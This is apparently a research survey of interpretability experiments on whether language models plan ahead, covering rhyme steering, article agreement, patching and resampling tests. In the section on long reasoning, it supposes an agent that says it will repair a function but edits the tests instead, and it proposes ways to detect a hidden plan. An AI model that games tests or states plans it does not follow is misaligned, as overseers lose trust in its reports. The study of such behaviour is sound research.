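A model that can solve a problem without writing may still rely on what it writes. In the addition experiment, gpt-oss-20b often relied on its written working for sums it could probably have done without it. AISI's mathematics results do not show whether the unwritten work took place within one forward pass or passed through cached states from one token to the next. Patching could help distinguish these possibilities, but it requires the ability to overwrite the model's states. The experiments described here used open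 models much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, so developers, or evaluators with the same access, would need to run such tests on the strongest models.

A simpler first test is to ask the model to do the task without written reasoning. If it consistently fails, it probably needs the written steps, and they are worth reading. If it succeeds, the text may be optional, and only an intervention on the words or the states can show whether the model used it.

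## Testing whether a model planned ahead

A language model's hidden states often contain information about words it has not yet written. This alone is not evidence of planning, because the model may never use the information. To claim that a model planned a word, a researcher has to show that an earlier hidden state caused the word and also shaped the text leading up to it.

### Two conditions for planning

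In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it shows both forward and backward planning, the two kinds found in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet. For an input of $n$ tokens, the planned token has to come at position $n+k$ with $k > 1$, so the next token doesn't count. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition is met. But the representation probably doesn't cause the model to write "is", which is easy to predict without knowing the capital, so the backward condition fails.

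Many earlier studies used probes to look for information about later text and treated success as evidence of planning. But a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that is only counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such experiment, in which models continued a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 8B, the probes' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, were 0.6–0.7.

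They then replaced the states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models they tested wrote the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The patch left the rest of the prompt in place, so a plan could have been stored at other positions. But the states the probes had read mostly did not determine the animal. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal. For example, one contained "a small, curious fox", where "rabbit" would have fit equally well.

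Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead such information reaches. They trained small models on artificial tasks, compressed the hidden states over each prompt into a single code, and calculated how much information the code contained about the model's state at each later token. When the models continued sentences from an invented grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. It lasted longer when they had to find a path through a network of points, and on short paths the code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. This would make sense if the models worked backwards from the goal.

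Each network had two correct paths and a decoy. The code carried more information about the correct path the model did not take than about the decoy, 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.45 times as much on long paths. The models therefore seem to represent alternatives they don't use. However, these measurements cannot show that the model used the information to write its path, because the prompt determines both the hidden states and which paths are correct, and so could produce the association between them.

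### States prepared for later use

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons a model might compute something that will be useful later. In pre-caching, the model prepares information at one position for use at later ones. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later. To tell them apart, the paper uses "myopic" training, which stops errors at later tokens from changing what the model computes at earlier ones. The results suggested little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2, but it mattered more in larger models.

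*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third source, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature that is useful at some positions at others where it isn't useful. This is another reason to distrust probes, since a feature that predicts a later word may be present only because the weights that compute it are useful elsewhere.

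They also found a task that small models could not learn without pre-caching. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the letter A. While reading the first half, the model has to mark each token that comes after an A, even though the marks do not help it predict the next random token. Models trained myopically never learned to do this.

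Pre-caching concerns how training shaped the model, whereas the two conditions for planning concern what a state does when the model runs. A feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" helps with the next token, so it could develop without pre-caching and still satisfy both conditions. A rhyme stored at a newline for use eight words later could be clear pre-caching, but it would count as backward planning only if it also influenced the words in between.

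### A test in five steps

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model selected a rhyme before it wrote the line. The following steps test both conditions:

1. Decode the later word, or its rhyme, from the hidden state at an earlier position such as the newline. A probe should do better there than at neighbouring positions, and better than a similar probe does on ordinary prose.
2. Replace or steer that state, and check whether the later word changes to match. The model should still have several words to write before it reaches the rhyme.
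3. With the change in place, have the model write the words in between, many times over.
4. Check whether the new words suit the new goal better than the original words do. It is not enough that they differ.
5. Keep the new words but remove the intervention, recompute the states for those words, and see whether the line still tends towards the new goal.

Step 2 tests forward planning, and steps 4 and 5 test backward planning. The comparison has the same form as the two-by-two design for separating words from states. Let $e$ be the model's own state at the newline and $e'$ the changed one. Let $w$ be the words that the model writes with $e$, and $w'$ the words that it writes with $e'$. If $Y$ is the chance that the line ends with the new goal, backward planning predicts

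$$Y(w', e') > Y(w, e') \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(w', e) > Y(w, e)$$

If, with the intervention active, the model produces the new rhyme as often after the original words as after the new ones, then the new words did not help set up the rhyme, however different they look from the original ones.

### Choosing "an" for "accountant"

The clearest evidence that open models plan ahead concerns words only two tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". The correct choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun, which the model has not yet written. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrote "an" in some of the cases that needed it, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80%.

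In the attribution graphs, features for the planned noun activated features that promote the right article. Setting the noun features to zero made the model less likely to write a correct "an" but hardly affected "a". Multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Changing random features had no such effect.

"Accountant" might promote "an" simply because the model stores the two words in similar directions. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, which left only this direct route. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through other features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This explanation fits less well with a second task, in which the larger models correctly continued "There were 5 dogs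 but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1", because "is 1 dog left" would have to be a single word too.

The ability did not extend to every kind of agreement. When choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no Qwen-3 model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. In a test of only ten Chinese sentences, swapping in the planning features from another sentence changed the measure word to match in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

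### Couplets in open models

Writing a couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had the models complete them. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its graphs suggest that it began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "a line is about to end" made the model attend back to the last word of the first line, which provided the sound to rhyme with.

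They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. But with the intervention still active, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the new ones. When the researchers kept the new words and removed the intervention, the original rhyme returned in nearly 60% of cases. With the original words, it appeared in nearly 100% of cases, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully. Overall, they found little backward planning.

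In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states over 85 lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and used the difference to steer the model at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In one example, steering towards "-ight" changed the model's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

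The test for backward planning removed the first line, the steering and the final word, then had the model fill in that word again. If the rest of the line prepares for a rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance even without those cues. All 23 models did, and steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their original one. In another experiment, steering at the end of a question changed both the noun in the answer and the choice of "a" or "an" before it.

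Part of the effect in the couplets could come from subject matter. Lines ending in "-ight" are often about light and night, so steering towards them may also introduce those themes. A line about darkness tends to end in "night" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering towards lines with the same theme but a different rhyme would show how much of the effect comes from the theme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where the model stores the rhyme. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the newline predicted the rhyme word much better than probes at the first word of the second line. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

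To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced hidden states with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. When they changed "fright" to "fear" in this way, one model continued "and hoped that" with "someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines with the new rhyme when they replaced every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
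|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. Replacing a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines (confidence interval 48–78%). Around layer 30, the effective place to intervene shifted from the last word to the newline. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information between the two positions. Replacing only the information these heads carried produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines.

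These percentages come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering test with more prompts gave the same pattern, with success rates of 85–95% at Gemma's newline. Maar and colleagues also found a strong newline effect in Gemma-3-27B, and another in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. This added evidence makes the result more secure than five pairs alone would. But Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so their experiment establishes forward planning and does not test the backward condition.

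### A corrected replication and a case of improvisation

In Lindsey and colleagues' couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions worked only at the newline. An early attempt to replicate this on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, appeared to succeed because interventions again worked at only one position. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin corrected this claim in July 2026. The effective position was the last token of the prompt, and the newline had no causal effect in these models. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, so an intervention at the last token could change that word directly, without any plan.

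In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then ran a larger set of tests on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Of 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effect was strongest at the last token. Random features also had their strongest effects there, although these were far smaller. A peak at one position can therefore reflect where any change affects the output most, rather than where the model selected its rhyme.

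In other runs, Jacopin intervened at the newline, when the model still had a whole line to write. In one set of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times, and the rhyme six words later did not change. This happened partly because the method had selected features that promote a word immediately. A final test avoided this problem by replacing the newline's entire hidden state, at every layer, with the state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4%, so if these models stored any plan at the newline, it had almost no influence.

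Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. To test for planning, they find features that promote a later word, suppress them, and let the model continue. They count the features as a plan if suppressing them changes the next token, changes at least one word in between, and makes the later word disappear.

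Of 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved, the test classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 unclassified. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket early instead of writing a comma and the sorting rule. The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one task, this version had features for both the right next step and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one led to the correct formula.

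These criteria miss any plan that doesn't affect the very next token. They also don't require the changed text to suit a different goal, so an intervention that only damages the program can look like the removal of a plan. The researchers excluded cases where the output became nonsense, but some damage is less obvious. The researchers also report that some features passed both tests even though most of the words those features promoted were unrelated to the task.

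### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line has the sound that the second line must match. Changing that word's hidden state, especially in the lower layers, is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvised until the end of the second line and then looked back for the rhyme would change its rhyme just as a model that had planned would. A changed rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the rest of the second line also changes to suit it.

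The studies largely agree about the newline, and none found a strong effect there in an open model with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Size is not sufficient, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B also showed almost no effect. Ma and Rui note that Qwen and Llama combine the comma and the newline into one token, whereas Gemma keeps them apart. Having a separate newline token may help Gemma models use it, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also have one and do not.

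The two tests of backward planning also differ in whether the original first line stays in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen kept it, so the prompt still contained a cue for the original rhyme after they removed the intervention. Maar and colleagues deleted it. When the first line remains, the second line could make a new rhyme somewhat more likely but still less likely than the original. This could explain why the original rhyme returned in nearly 60% of the Qwen-3 couplets, but not why the new words failed to help while the steering was still active. Running both tests on the same lines and models would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

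Steering towards a rhyme sound tests for a looser plan than steering towards "rabbit", because many words fit the rhyme and the line needs less preparation. The choice of tool also affects which plans a test can detect. A method that selects features by the words they promote may miss a feature that represents a word without promoting it yet, and an autoencoder may have no feature for the plan. Replacing the whole hidden state avoids both problems but doesn't show which part of the state mattered.

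### Whether a plan lasts

An experiment at one position cannot show what happens to a plan as the model writes. The model might keep reading the goal from the position where it first stored it, copy the goal into the states of later words, or write words that lead towards the goal. In the last case, the model could rebuild the goal from the text even if the original state were gone.

Two further interventions would separate these possibilities. Change the newline state so that the model aims for a new word, let it write half the line, then restore the original newline state. In one version, keep the states stored for the new half-line. In the other, recompute them from the text:

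| How the model keeps the goal | Newline restored, later states kept | Newline restored, later states recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the newline | Old goal returns | Old goal returns |
| It copies the goal into later states | New goal survives | Old goal returns |
| It writes words that lead to the goal | New goal survives | New goal survives |

Recomputing the later states is step 5 of the test, applied halfway through the line. None of the studies above ran the version that keeps those states, but their results suggest that the models mostly go back to the first line for the goal. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line from every word of the second. Inserting these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59–93% of the steering's effect in four examples. Ma and Rui found that replacing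 the states at any single word of the second line never changed the rhyme, so no single word seemed to store a copy of the goal strong enough to redirect the line.

Resampling can show how settled a plan is. If 100 continuations from the same newline end in "rabbit" 60 times and "habit" 40 times, the newline state can only have set the odds, because it was identical in every run. The words sampled later determined which ending appeared. Resampling after each word of the line shows when the odds changed. If a probe also tracks the two candidates at each position, it can show whether the model's internal preference changed before or after a word that favoured one of them. A change only after such a word suggests that the model revised its plan to fit the text. A change before the word is consistent with a revised plan that then shaped the text, but researchers would need to change the state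 to confirm this. None of these planning studies combined resampling and probes in this way.

### Forced detours

Another test is to insert words that don't fit the suspected goal and see whether the model still reaches it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a short version of this test by supplying the wrong article or verb. With the right article, models above 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time. With the wrong article, the best models still wrote it 30–40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant".

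The results for verbs were different. After the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number almost every time, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did so much less often. If the researchers supplied "is", these models tended to write "1", even when that was the wrong count. Yet they were better than the small models at choosing the verb themselves. So a model may have planned ahead even if it abandons its goal when researchers change an earlier word.

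A model could also reach the goal without having planned it. After the wrong article, the prompt about financial records still calls for an accountant, and the model could work this out again from the text. A better test would combine the detour with an intervention on the plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a couplet ends in "rabbit" 70% of the time, and that the experimenter inserts "a powerful" after "His hunger was", which suits "habit" better. If the experimenter leaves the newline state intact, the line now ends in "rabbit" 25% of the time. If the experimenter suppresses the "rabbit" features, the figure is 5%. Both conditions contain the inserted words, so the difference of 20 percentage points comes from the plan rather than from those words.

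The experimenter should use detours that the model sometimes takes on its own, since models often ignore foreign text. Recording how the line changes after the detour also helps. A model that adds a comparison to end on "rabbit" is adapting its route to the goal, while one that writes "a powerful rabbit" is only repeating a word that its features promote. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this combined test.

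### Hidden and written plans in long reasoning

Reasoning models usually write their plans down, and resampling has shown that such sentences can redirect a solution. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* describes a recurring pattern in which the model attends to text far back, writes a token that introduces a new step, and then writes an "anchor" token to which many later tokens attend. Giving these tokens more weight in training improved results on reasoning tasks. This suggests that the tokens matter, but attention patterns do not show whether the model had represented the step before writing it.

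Suppose an agent has to make a failing program pass its tests. It writes "I'll repair the function", but a few hundred tokens later it edits the tests. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model was going to follow its written plan until something changed, or whether it represented the edit to the tests before it wrote the sentence.

The researcher can start by sampling continuations from just before and just after the written plan. If the agent edits the tests in 60% of runs from both points, writing the plan made no difference to that choice. That would not show that a hidden plan existed, because the agent might decide much later in each run, after the repair proved difficult. Sampling from later points would show when the edit became likely. If the rate were already close to 100% before the written plan, something in the earlier text or states would have settled the outcome.

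Two interventions can then separate the sentence from the states before it:

| What drives the later steps | Replace the written plan, keep earlier states | Keep the written plan, change earlier states |
|---|---|---|
| The written plan | Later steps follow the new plan | Later steps stay the same |
| A hidden plan | Later steps stay the same | Later steps change |
| Both | Later steps change partly | Later steps change partly |

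The replacement states should come from a run with a different goal, and the software should recompute all the states after them. If a hidden plan drives the later steps, the written plan may not describe it accurately. To check, the researcher can change the earlier states and let the model write the plan again. If the written plan changes along with the later actions, it probably described the hidden plan. If only the actions change, the written plan is a poor predictor of what the model will do.

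Bogdan and colleagues replaced written plans, and Mouseli and Moayedi swapped reasoning between agents, but none of the studies covered here has applied both interventions to a plan in a long reasoning trace. The main difficulty is that the goal is often an action rather than a word. A probe can look for "rabbit" in advance, but "edit the tests" can take many forms. Two ideas for handling this are still proposals. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the hidden states for such an action and tracing its causes. Nainani and colleagues suggest watching for features that promote words absent from the input, which would not require knowing the later text.

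Results from couplets may also be a poor guide to how much reasoning models plan. In pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for a word still receives the correct next token from the training text, so it does not have to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from what it wrote, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest may create more pressure to plan. Applying the five steps to the same model before and after reinforcement learning would test this.
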